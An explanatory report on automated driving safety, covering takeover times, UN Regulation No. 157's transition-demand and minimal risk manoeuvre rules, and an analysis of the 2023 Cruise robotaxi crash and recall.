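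The length of the nap made little difference, and takeover times rose most clearly after the lightest stage of sleep. A prompt response after deep sleep therefore did not show that the driver was fit to drive. The takeover took place on a straight road without traffic, which is close to the easiest case. For comparison, Tomzig and colleagues cite aviation guidelines that keep pilots off duty for 15 to 20 minutes after a nap.

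People who have been asleep take much longer than 30 seconds to resume control when nobody hurries them. Diederichs, Hermanns and colleagues (2025) recorded 33 such drives by nine people who had napped. The drivers needed 1.5 minutes on average and about 3.5 minutes at most. Nine people are too few to set a limit, but the result suggests that drivers should nap only at Level 4, where the car can wait for them.

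A driver who has had a heart attack won't respond even after 3.5 minutes. Experiments can't safely include such cases, and they often leave out ordinary failures to respond as well. Zhang and colleagues point out that a driver who never reacts has no takeover time to average, so the published means are too low.

### What simulators leave out

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 experiments, only five of which used a real car. Nobody can get hurt in a simulator, which may make drivers slower to respond. But volunteers also know they are in an experiment and expect something to happen, which makes them faster.

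Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded about half a second faster when they could anticipate the demand to take over. In 92 of the 129 experiments, each person went through several conditions, so many recorded takeovers were not that person's first. A private driver might go for weeks without a demand and then get one after an hour of watching films. The nearest equivalent in a simulator is a person's first takeover, but even that usually follows a practice drive.

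Real-car experiments remove some of these problems. In a "Wizard of Oz" car, a hidden person drives while the participant believes, or is asked to imagine, that the car is driving itself. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, put eight professional driving assessors in such a car in real traffic jams. They report that responses are faster on the road than in simulators and get faster over repeated rides, though eight experts are a poor sample of the public. In other real-car experiments, for up to 15 seconds after the demand to take over, drivers looked at the road ahead less than manual drivers do, which fits the German simulator results.

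Liang and colleagues also cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, which took 1.14 seconds on average. Those drivers were presumably trained to supervise test cars, as Uber's operators were in Tempe, so the figure doesn't apply to a driver reading a magazine.

Experiments also assume that the car issues the demand in time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two cars that drifted out of their lanes at the limits of their abilities. One warned the driver 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds. These seem to have been driver assistance systems, and a Level 3 car should do much better. But a car can give seven seconds' notice only if it detects the problem seven seconds ahead. If it doesn't detect its own error, as with the robotaxis that passed school buses, the driver gets no demand.

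### Can people serve as the fallback?

The case for Level 3 starts with a comparison to Level 2, which most drivers have now and must supervise constantly. A Level 3 car has to alert the driver to take over, and a sound gets people's attention well. Level 2 drivers respond about half a second faster in Zhang and colleagues' model, but that small advantage depends on whether they have kept watching.

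Many takeover demands are also predictable. A car's map can show that the motorway ends in two kilometres, and often that there are roadworks ahead. The car can then give a minute's notice, so it hardly matters whether the driver takes 2 seconds or 25 to resume control. Practice, better interfaces and a ban on handheld phones would also help.

Sudden problems are much harder for drivers to handle, because a failed sensor or an unexpected obstacle may leave them only a few seconds. The system can demand a takeover early only if its sensors detect the problem far ahead. In traffic simulations of a 50-kilometre stretch of Greek highway, Sekadakis found that takeovers reduced the time margins between vehicles regardless of the time budget. A more reliable system also issues fewer demands, so its users get less practice at taking over.

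Those who would skip Level 3 argue that some drivers will never respond to a takeover request, so the car must be able to handle this safely. They add that a car that can do so everywhere in its ODD is already at Level 4. Some manufacturers have recently paused their Level 3 systems, citing weak demand, expensive hardware and a narrow ODD, and some of them may go straight to Level 4.

The experiments support relying on drivers for planned handovers with plenty of notice, but not in emergencies, because after seven seconds one driver in ten may not have resumed control and many of the others will not yet have checked a mirror. This favours Level 3 in slow motorway traffic, where the car has more time to deal with a problem itself and stopping in the lane is less dangerous than at full speed. The argument for waiting for Level 4 is stronger at 110 km/h, but until Level 4 arrives, drivers on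 those roads will be using Level 2 systems, which require them to notice a problem as well as respond to it.

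## UN Regulation No. 157: what the car does if the driver does not respond

In takeover experiments, some drivers needed more than ten seconds to resume control, and a driver who has had a heart attack can't resume it at all. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) specifies what a Level 3 car must do in such cases. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which may drive only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation.

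### Checking that the driver can respond

The system can start only if the driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over. If the driver then leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt, the car must issue a transition demand.

A car can detect that the driver has left the seat more easily than it can tell whether a seated driver is awake. It must have detected at least two separate signs that the driver is available in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. Otherwise it must give a distinct warning at once, and if the driver doesn't react within 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand. Unlike the gaze monitors in Level 2 cars, these checks don't require the driver to watch the road.

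The table covers a driver who falls asleep just after showing both signs. It gives the latest time the regulation allows for each step, except the start of the stop, for which it gives the earliest.

| Event | Time | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The car warns the driver | 30 seconds | 500 m | 1,083 m |
| It issues a transition demand | 45 seconds | 750 m | 1,625 m |
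| It escalates the demand | 49 seconds | 817 m | 1,769 m |
| The minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) begins | 55 seconds | 917 m | 1,986 m |
| The car is at a standstill | 59 or 64 seconds | 951 m | 2,149 m |

At 130 km/h the car could therefore travel more than two kilometres while the driver sleeps. This is less dangerous than sleeping in a Level 2 car, but for about a minute the driver can't act as the fallback. Manufacturers may set stricter limits, because the regulation lets the system judge a driver unavailable at any time.

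### Ten seconds, then a stop

Most transition demands should have other causes. For a planned event, such as reaching the driver's exit, the car must issue the demand early enough that it could still stop before the exit if nobody responded. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or a load that has fallen from a truck, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. The same applies to any failure that prevents the system from meeting the regulation.

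The demand starts with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. Within four seconds it must become more insistent and include a vibration or similar physical cue, unless the car is stationary. Films and other entertainment on the car's own screens stop as soon as the demand begins, but this rule does not apply to the driver's phone. Meanwhile the car keeps driving and may slow down, but it shouldn't stop unless the situation requires it.

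Drivers can take over by steering, braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. They can also take over by only holding the wheel, if the car confirms that they are attentive. Looking mainly at the road ahead counts as attentive, so a driver can resume control without having checked a mirror.

If the driver does not respond, the car must begin an MRM, but no sooner than ten seconds after the demand. This is a minimum, and the regulation sets no maximum. The car switches on its hazard lights and should brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared (m/s²), although it may brake harder for a moment to rouse the driver. At a speed of v metres per second, it covers

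10 × v + v² / (2 × 4)

metres between the demand and the standstill.

| Speed | Ten seconds of driving | Braking at 4 m/s² | Total distance | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 14 seconds |
| 110 km/h | 306 m | 117 m | 422 m | 18 seconds |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 19 seconds |

*Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* (Karakaya, 2024) gives the same 14 and 19 seconds. A car that holds 130 km/h during the ten seconds must therefore issue the demand at least 524 metres before the exit. If it slows gently instead, at 2 m/s², this distance falls to about 294 metres.

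Once the car has stopped, the system switches off and the hazard lights stay on. The car can't move away without manual input, and the driver can't reactivate the system until the next engine start. The provisions on the manoeuvre do not require the car to call for help, which would matter most to a driver who is ill.

### When ten seconds is too long

After a severe failure, the car may begin the MRM immediately and brake harder than 4 m/s². Severe failures include the loss of an electronic control unit, the power supply or the brakes, and a sudden loss of tyre pressure. A single failed sensor does not normally count as severe. If the commuter's radar fails at 110 km/h, the car must therefore issue a demand and keep driving for ten seconds using its remaining sensors.

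An obstacle can also be too close for the car to wait ten seconds for the driver to respond. A system approved for 130 km/h must be able to detect objects at least 150 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in 4.2 seconds at that speed. The car must be able to stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle or before a blockage in its lane, whereas in many takeover experiments the driver had to avoid the obstacle. Braking from 130 km/h at 5 m/s² takes about 130 metres, which leaves the system roughly half a second to react. If rain reduces the detection range or the tyres' grip, the system has to drive more slowly.

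When braking at less than 5 m/s² would not prevent a collision, the car must perform an emergency manoeuvre. It can use its full braking power and swerve within its lane. It may cross into another lane only if its sensors can assess the traffic there and swerving is at least as safe as braking. Afterwards the system carries on driving, whereas an MRM ends in a standstill unless the driver takes over.

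All this depends on the system detecting the danger. The regulation addresses functional insufficiencies by stating that a single perception malfunction without a failure "should not induce hazardous event". Manufacturers must show the approval authority's testers how their design achieves this. But most of the regulation's requirements use "shall", so the "should" here looks like an admission that nobody can guarantee it.

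### The competent and careful driver

The regulation defines unreasonable risk by comparison with a car driven manually by a competent and careful driver. One of its annexes models such a driver when another vehicle cuts in, when the vehicle ahead moves out of the lane and reveals an obstacle, and when the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. If the modelled driver could have prevented the collision, the automated car should prevent it too. Approval authorities can use either of two models as guidance.

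| | Model that reacts to danger | Model that anticipates danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When it notices a cut-in | The other vehicle is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane | The two vehicles' paths and speeds imply an unsafe gap |
| Delay before braking | 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, then 0.75 seconds | 0.75 seconds |
| Hardest braking | 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²), or 0.85 g (about 8.3 m/s²) once the other vehicle is fully in front | 6 m/s² |

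The anticipating driver starts gently, with up to 4 m/s², and brakes harder only as the gap becomes critical.

For cut-ins there is also a binding formula. The car must avoid a collision with a slower vehicle that cuts in at a steady speed if the time to collision is greater than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term allows for braking at 6 m/s² and the second for a short delay. Suppose the automated car is doing 130 km/h and the other vehicle 80 km/h. The limit is then 1.5 seconds, or a gap of about 21 metres, measured when the other vehicle's tyre is 30 cm over the lane marking. The sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that. If the other vehicle cuts in closer, the car must still reduce the risk, but a collision does not by itself break this rule.

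This is a useful benchmark because it is specific enough to simulate, but it covers a small part of what a careful driver does. Its braking values assume good grip. The modelled driver never steers around anything and never mistakes one object for another, so the models can't show whether a car's sensors would recognise an overturned trailer. The published examples for the model that reacts to danger stop at 60 km/h. Pedestrians have a separate rule, which requires the car to avoid an unobstructed person crossing at walking pace, but only at up to 60 km/h. Above that, the car only needs "strategies to reduce the potential for a collision". (Track tests and drives on public roads are separate parts of the approval.)

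### From 60 to 130 km/h

The original version of the regulation, in force from January 2021, limited the system to 60 km/h and a single lane. *ALKS*, a page by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, describes such a system as primarily a traffic jam assistant.

In September 2020, before the regulation took effect, Germany proposed raising the speed limit to 130 km/h and allowing lane changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2020), which reproduces the meeting report, eleven delegations broadly supported the proposals, Switzerland opposed the higher speed, and Japan, Canada and the US did not support the proposals. The UN body responsible adopted the changes in June 2022, and they took effect in January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of the four supplements since then mention no change to the takeover timings, and it reports that a proposed fifth would exempt systems approved under the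 broader UN regulation of 2026.

A car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during an MRM, which normally means that it can try to reach the hard shoulder. This matters because drivers approaching a stopped car need much more distance to stop at higher speeds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 48 metres to stop from 60 km/h and about 163 metres from 130 km/h.

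### In the lane or on the shoulder

The 2024 standard ISO 23793-1 distinguishes three types of MRM. In a straight stop the car only brakes, in an in-lane stop it also steers to follow its lane, and in a road-shoulder stop it moves out of traffic onto the shoulder. *Minimum Risk Maneuver Strategy for Automated Driving System Under Multiple Conditions* (2026), a simulation study from Keio University in Japan, explains that the standard ranks a road-shoulder stop above an in-lane stop. Once an MRM has begun, the car should generally not switch to a more complex type. UN Regulation No. 157 is less prescriptive and requires the car to stop where this reduces the risk most in the circumstances.

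The Keio researchers simulated a car on a motorway that had to stop after losing some of its sensors. In one scenario the car had lost its lidar and rear radars, so it could not detect a vehicle approaching from behind. It was travelling at 79 km/h, and the other vehicle, 50 metres back, was doing 108 km/h. When the car braked steadily at 4 m/s², exactly the UN limit, the other vehicle hit it after 2.75 seconds. (A rough calculation from the published starting values puts the collision somewhat later, but still predicts one.)

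The researchers' own strategy avoided this collision. The car assumed a fast vehicle was in the area it couldn't see, held its speed whenever the road ahead allowed, and began its final braking only after five seconds. The simulation also assumed that the driver behind would react within two seconds to a warning displayed on the car, which a distracted driver might not do.

In another scenario, the car had lost its front radars and lidar. It braked as if a stationary object stood where it had last detected the vehicle ahead, and stopped 1.3 metres short of that point. The researchers concede that braking for an imaginary object could cause a collision if the vehicle behind is closer or faster than in their test.

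The only shoulder stop went well. The car was in the middle of three lanes, waited for a vehicle on its right, changed lanes after 7.5 seconds and entered the shoulder after 12. However, the failed radars were on its left, and its sensors on the right still worked apart from the shared lidar. The study doesn't test a shoulder stop with poor sensing on the shoulder side, and it doesn't compare lane and shoulder stops in the same traffic. In its analysis, a car that loses its right-hand camera can't stop on the shoulder, and one that loses its front cameras can only stop in a straight line.

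The UN rules allow smaller margins for a lane change during an MRM than for an ordinary one. For example, if the car has slowed to 80 km/h and is to move right, ahead of a vehicle doing 130 km/h, it needs a gap of about 60 metres for an ordinary lane change and 43 metres during an MRM, with the same allowance for reaction time. The car should also normally wait three seconds after the MRM begins before changing lanes. Braking at 4 m/s² during that wait would slow it from 130 to 87 km/h and make merging harder, so gentler braking would often be wiser.

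Which stop is safer depends on how long the car will stand there. Let c be the chance of a crash while changing lanes, a and b the chances per minute of being hit in the lane and on the shoulder, and T the minutes until someone moves the car. If the crashes are equally severe, the shoulder is better when

c < (a − b) × T.

Suppose T is 20 minutes and b is 1 in 20,000. On a fast road where a is 1 in 1,000, moving to the shoulder is justified if the lane-change risk is at most 1.9%. In a slow jam where a is 1 in 10,000, the limit is only 0.1%. These rates are invented, but they suggest that a car on a fast road should try hard to reach the shoulder while it can still see the lanes it must cross. In a jam, or with no view of those lanes, it should usually stay where it is.

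### Drivers who intervene too late

A driver may wake up or look up while the car is stopping itself. Karakaya tested what drivers then do in a simulator, where 56 people experienced two minimum risk manoeuvres, one ending in the car's own lane and the other on the shoulder. Nearly two thirds intervened during one of the manoeuvres. On average, they first intervened after six seconds, when the car had already begun to stop, and most overtook the obstacle on the left. Some failed to notice traffic from behind, and four crashed.

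For half the participants, the simulator ignored the pedals and made the steering wheel very hard to turn. Many of them intervened anyway, and this half had more crashes and other dangerous events in total than the other half. This doesn't show that blocking drivers is always a bad idea, because these drivers could still turn the wheel by force.

Under the UN rules, drivers can intervene during an MRM, but the car may reduce or suppress a driver's input that would cause an imminent collision. Doing so could have prevented crashes like these if the car's rear sensors were working.

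### Evidence from real roads

Karakaya could not convert the simulator crashes into a real-world risk, because it was unknown how often automated cars would perform MRMs. Records required by the regulation could supply much of this information. Every car must record each transition demand and its cause, each deactivation by the driver and each MRM, with times accurate to one second. Comparing these records across a fleet would show how many demands went unanswered and how many were issued because the driver was already unavailable.

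National law determines who can see the records. In May 2026 the UK proposed requiring manufacturers to report critical incidents to the approval authority, according to GlobalAutoRegs. That would help investigators, but an unanswered demand that ends in an uneventful stop might not count as critical. To estimate how often drivers fail to respond, researchers would also need records of those stops and of the demands that drivers answered.

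### What Mercedes and BMW sold

Mercedes-Benz, with Drive Pilot, and BMW, with Personal Pilot L3, were the first carmakers to win approval for Level 3 systems in Europe, according to Movemnt's *BMW and Mercedes scrap plans for Level 3 autonomy*. In the US, which doesn't apply the UN regulation, Drive Pilot worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph, according to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. Buyers paid for the hardware and then $2,500 a year. EVMagz adds that drivers had ten seconds to respond to a demand to take over.

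*The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* (Dnistran, January 2026) reported that Mercedes had temporarily dropped Drive Pilot. According to the German newspaper Handelsblatt, as cited by EVMagz, the company's reasons were high costs, technical complexity and limited demand. Movemnt reports that Mercedes and BMW also blamed regulation. By April, S&P Global Mobility (2026) was referring to BMW's "former" Level 3 system. Neither company was offering Level 3 in its newest models by then, although either may have changed course since.

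Both have turned to supervised systems. S&P Global Mobility reports that BMW's allows hands-free motorway driving at up to 130 km/h for a fraction of what the company's Level 3 system cost. It is no doubt cheaper partly because the car needs less equipment to operate without a driver.

Mercedes is still pursuing Level 3, and WardsAuto reports that it is developing a version for speeds of up to 130 km/h (81 mph). To sell that version under the UN rules, Mercedes will have to show that the car can change lanes during an MRM, a requirement that never applied to systems limited to 60 km/h.

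## San Francisco, October 2023: a stopping manoeuvre that dragged a pedestrian

A minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) is supposed to reduce risk when normal driving has to end. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi, which ran her over and stopped. A twentieth of a second later, the robotaxi performed an MRM. It set off again to pull over, with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

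The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and had nobody on board. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent that reconstructs the crash from the car's data. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the timelines scattered through both documents and drew safety lessons, which were outside the purpose of both documents.

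### From the crosswalk to the final stop

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
| --- | --- |
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk; the robotaxi is doing 5.5 mph and accelerating |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane; it is doing 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 | A Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without having braked |
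| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane; the robotaxi is 6.6 metres from the point where it will hit her |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer right, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again and reaches 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | It detects a problem with its wheels and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

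Both cars had a green light, and the woman was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The Nissan's driver fled.

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have missed the woman if it had started braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. It started half a second later. A human driver would probably have hit her too, because drivers typically need at least 1.1 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect. Exponent also concluded that the robotaxi might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. That is hard to reconcile with its calculation, because the Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before the robotaxi had to start braking. The software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either path would conflict with the robotaxi's.

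Koopman also criticises how the robotaxi approached the crosswalk. Its speed more than doubled while the pedestrian was walking across its lane, because the software predicted that she would be clear of the lane in time. The prediction was correct, but accelerating left the car less time to respond if something unexpected happened. Koopman thinks the car may also have broken California's rules on approaching pedestrians in crosswalks.

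The software lost track of her about two seconds before the impact and then recognised her only intermittently. It braked because it detected something in the road ahead and treated any such object as a possible person. This cautious default worked as intended, but too late to prevent the collision.

### Why the car moved again

After a collision, the software in Cruise's cars estimated what the car had hit, where the impact was on the car and how severe it was. It then automatically either kept the car where it had stopped or made it pull over out of traffic.

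The software counted anything that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian for this purpose, so its failure to keep recognising the woman made no difference. However, she was so close to the car that its body largely hid her from the lidars, and the software misjudged her position. It concluded that the collision had been on the side of the car and therefore ordered an "outermost lane stop" instead of an emergency stop.

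The car was already in the outermost lane, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled on the map, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place and kept searching for a better one. According to Exponent, the car would apparently have stayed still if either the software had identified the collision correctly or the map had been correct.

The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to one of the car's cameras throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. It stopped the car only because her body was holding the car back, which made one wheel turn by a different amount from the others. The software detected this as a loss of driving ability and put the car into a degraded state. Otherwise, Koopman notes, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Exponent says the degraded state triggered an "immediate stop", but the car took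 another three seconds to stop from less than 8 mph.

Exponent found no hardware or software failure behind the crash. It was a functional insufficiency, like the errors around school buses, but here it affected the fallback itself. After many faults, such as a failing radar on a motorway, a car should usually leave the traffic lane if it can, but it must not move at all with a person underneath. The software has to detect which situation it is in, and a collision can prevent this by putting a person where the sensors can't detect them. A separate fallback computer, as in Kopetz's design, could have approved the same manoeuvre if it had checked only that the road ahead was clear.

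Koopman proposes that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after any detected collision. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. One of them later described seeing the woman on the bonnet and hearing the bumps. If the car had stayed still, they would have had time to keep it there.

The cost of waiting is that the car stands in traffic for longer. Take the invented rates from the earlier comparison of lane and shoulder stops in slow traffic. A stopped car had a 1 in 10,000 chance per minute of being hit in the lane and a 1 in 20,000 chance on the shoulder. Waiting one minute for an operator then adds a risk of

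1/10,000 − 1/20,000 = 1/20,000.

If dragging a person is as bad as the crash that waiting might cause, the car should pull over at once only if the chance that somebody is underneath is below 1 in 20,000. A car that has just hit something it can't identify has no basis for putting the chance that low. The threshold would be higher on a fast motorway, where each minute in the lane is more dangerous, but the chance would still have to be very small.

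Koopman suspects that public pressure influenced Cruise's design. The company had drawn heavy criticism for stranded robotaxis that blocked streets in San Francisco. A car that clears the lane quickly causes fewer traffic jams, but it has less time to check whether moving is safe.

### The recall

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the collision software in 950 vehicles. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) says the software could make a car pull over when it should stay still, after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of it. Cruise says the car would have remained stationary on 2 October with the new software. The company had already installed the update in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in the others before they drove without supervision again.

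The remedy deals with the most harmful decision, but the filing omits the mislabelled map and the software's failure to respond to a collision in the next lane. The car had slowed by only half a mile per hour when it hit the woman, and Koopman points out that its hard braking came after the impact, but the filing says it "braked aggressively" beforehand. NHTSA also had broader concerns. It had opened an investigation after two reports of crashes involving pedestrians, and it also found two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

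Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that, without the fix, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles when the crash happened. The chance of at least one such collision in five million miles is about 39% at the pessimistic rate and about 5% at the optimistic one. The crash therefore fits the pessimistic end of the range better, though a single event is weak evidence. The defect would matter for a large fleet even at the optimistic rate. At the two million miles a week that Waymo was driving in 2025, such a collision would occur about once a year at that rate and every five weeks at the pessimistic one.

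Cruise was slow to learn from the crash and to share what it knew. That night, it first classified the crash as minor. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood showing how far the car had moved, and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators the next day. Yet its first two written reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead regulators, but it did not interview any regulators. The fleet kept driving with the same software for more than three weeks, until California suspended Cruise's permits and the company paused driverless operation everywhere.

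Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, objects that Cruise blacked out much of Exponent's analysis in the published investigation, even the number of cameras on the car. Cruise also withheld exactly which measurements led the software to report a side collision. Engineers at other companies would benefit from knowing this, because their cars may have similar blind spots close to the body.

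### Is a minimal risk condition a safe state?

Under J3016, the minimal risk condition (MRC) is a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Moving to the kerb after the San Francisco crash might have made a second one less likely, which is all the definition requires, but it made the woman's injuries worse. Koopman concludes that "minimal risk" is at best a relative term. He would not let a car move until it is clear where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who might be under the car.

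Bryant Walker Smith, who had criticised the definition as too lenient before the crash, would judge a stop against the one that a working automated driving system (ADS) should have achieved, according to his post for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. That normally means stopping outside the traffic lanes, unless the road or a part of the car other than the ADS makes this impossible. The San Francisco crash is an awkward case for this standard because the best available stop, which the car made 1.78 seconds after the impact, was in a traffic lane. Smith's standard can allow for that only if a person under the car counts as an obstacle in the driving environment. That seems a natural reading, but his own examples involve a broken driveshaft, a blizzard and a deer.

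Smith had also proposed ranking the places where a car might stop, from the current lane through narrow and wide shoulders to a parking lot or even the entrance of a hospital emergency department. For a passenger having a heart attack, the hospital entrance would be much better than a shoulder. In *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, an industry group, likewise set out to match the stop to the surroundings and the state of the vehicle.

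Cruise's cars already had a hierarchy of this kind, which Exponent's annex reproduces.

| Degraded state | Condition of the car | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A harmless fault | Finish the shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, with tighter limits if necessary, and return to the depot |
| 3 | A fault that threatens the ability to drive | Pull over at a safe place |
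| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow down gradually on the backup system, steering clear of places such as intersections |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

These responses depend on how well the car can still drive. This works well for hardware faults, but it would not have protected the woman, because the car was in none of these states when it hit her. A separate set of rules governed collisions, and those rules relied on the car's mistaken classification of the crash as a side impact. A hierarchy of responses also needs to account for the situation around the car and give "do not move" the highest priority whenever somebody may be trapped.

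Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, argue for hierarchies of minimal risk conditions (MRCs) because systems can degrade in many ways. They regard the MRC as a way to keep a car within its operational design domain, so that the safety case remains valid. In their view, whether an MRC is acceptable depends on how often the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, how risky the stopping position is, and how quickly somebody resolves the stop.

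A simple way to combine the three is to multiply them. Let f be the number of stops per hour of driving, r the chance per minute of being hit while stopped, and T the minutes until the stop ends. The risk per hour of driving is then

f × r × T.

Suppose, using invented figures, that one car stops in a fast traffic lane once in 10,000 hours and moves on after 10 minutes. If its chance of being hit while stopped is 1 in 1,000 per minute, its risk is 1 in a million per hour. Another car always reaches the shoulder, where the chance is only 1 in 20,000 per minute, but it stops once in 100 hours and waits 40 minutes for help. Its risk is 20 in a million per hour, so choosing between the cars only by where they stop would mean choosing the riskier one.

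The product omits the danger of the manoeuvre itself, which was what mattered in San Francisco, and the danger of driving off again afterwards.

### What the remote operator has to decide

Most research on MRMs does not cover what happens after the car has stopped. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, examine this period for privately owned cars that can drive without a fallback user on certain roads. They list nearly 30 reasons for an MRM in three groups. The first covers problems within the ODD, such as a crash, a power failure, a lost radio link or sudden ice. The second covers reaching the limits of the ODD. The third covers events that the designers overlooked or underestimated, including passengers misbehaving.

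The reason a car stopped affects what it can do afterwards. A car that stopped for heavy rain can drive on when the rain eases, but one that has lost a power supply may be able to drive slowly to an exit or may have to wait for a tow truck. Kröger and Brettin assume that a remote operator normally decides what the car does next. The table summarises the options they discuss.

| Where the car stopped | After a component failure | After an ODD exit or unexpected event |
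| --- | --- | --- |
| Motorway lane | Try to limp to the shoulder if the car is controllable | Check immediately whether the trip can continue |
| Motorway shoulder | Stay, limp to the next exit or, if it is less risky, rejoin traffic | Stay, or rejoin traffic if the cause has gone |
| Lane in a town or on a rural road | Move aside unless moving adds risk | Move aside slowly unless that is too risky outside the ODD |
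| Side of a town or rural road | Stay and arrange recovery | Stay, or rejoin traffic once the cause has gone |

Moving a stopped car always carries risk. The connection to the operator might drop halfway, a damaged car might swerve into a faster lane, and drivers who have got used to a stationary car may not expect it to move. Even when the car works perfectly, rejoining motorway traffic from a standstill can be more dangerous than staying on the shoulder. Sometimes the operator has to choose between staying and moving when both carry an unacceptable risk.

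Kröger and Brettin worked through five of the reasons with "scenario trees". Each tree starts from one reason and branches at yes-or-no questions, such as whether a backup is available, until it reaches an outcome. In most of the resulting scenarios, the car could start an MRM and reach an MRC. In some, it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or its own design limits. Many scenarios ended with the car returning to traffic temporarily, sometimes with a partly defective ADS. The operator was responsible for that decision.

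The trees came from two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants. They show what can happen, but their branches have no probabilities. The cases also seem to have started from technical failures such as a lost power supply or data link, so they don't cover a car that has just hit somebody.

The operator has to find out why the car stopped, judge the situation inside and outside it, confirm that the cause has gone, and plan a way back into traffic or off the road. This work can come suddenly after hours of monotony, and several cars may need attention at once. Most of the information comes from the car's own sensors, which may be the part that has failed. Kröger and Brettin find it paradoxical that designers removed the human driver to prevent human error and then gave the hardest decisions to a human who is not in the car.

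The San Francisco crash partly supports both sides of this argument. The remote staff quickly understood from video and sound what the software had missed, and another computer might have missed it too. But they did not stop the car, and after the crash they reported a serious injury as a minor collision. A remote operator is most useful if the car waits for an answer before it moves.

### The conditions for moving again

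*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's conditions for approving the automated driving system of a fully automated vehicle. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the vehicle may leave the minimal risk condition only once its self-checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause of the manoeuvre is gone. After a traffic accident, it may resume normal operation only once the same kind of check has confirmed that it is in a safe operational state.

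These conditions might not have kept Cruise's car still even if they had applied in California. They allow a car to check itself without an operator, and the checks on Cruise's car had found nothing wrong when it set off again. The regulation also requires the ADS to aim to stop after an accident and to perform an MRM. If the brief halt was only the first part of that response, the car had not yet reached an MRC, so the condition for leaving one would not have applied. Other provisions would count against the manoeuvre, since the ADS must give the highest priority to protecting human life. But that is a general duty, and the designers of Cruise's software presumably thought that pulling over fulfilled it.

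The EU regulation restricts some movements after a stop. An operator may ask the ADS to use its remaining capabilities to move the vehicle to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h, but may not drive it remotely. If the manufacturer provides for it, a person on site may drive the vehicle at up to the same speed, including by remote control from up to 10 metres away. The low speed makes another collision less harmful, but it would do little for a person trapped underneath, because a car at 6 km/h covers 20 feet in less than four seconds.

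The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) left these conditions unchanged and added rules for automated parking. One of its tests is closer to the kind of check needed after the San Francisco crash. The tester places a small object near a parked car, and the system must detect it and keep the car stationary. The test covers only parking systems and objects around the car, not under it, but a similar check after every collision would be a reasonable requirement for robotaxis.

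Kröger and Brettin find the existing rules too vague about recovery. The EU condition specifies when a vehicle may leave its stop, but not what should happen if the cause can't be removed or if the car has lost only part of its capability. Manufacturers have to specify this in their operating manuals. National rules and standards also differ. Germany expects the operator to check manoeuvres that the stopped car proposes, while in Switzerland only a driver on site may move a car whose ADS can't do it. The standard ISO 23793-1 always requires human interaction before operation resumes, whereas the EU accepts self-checks.

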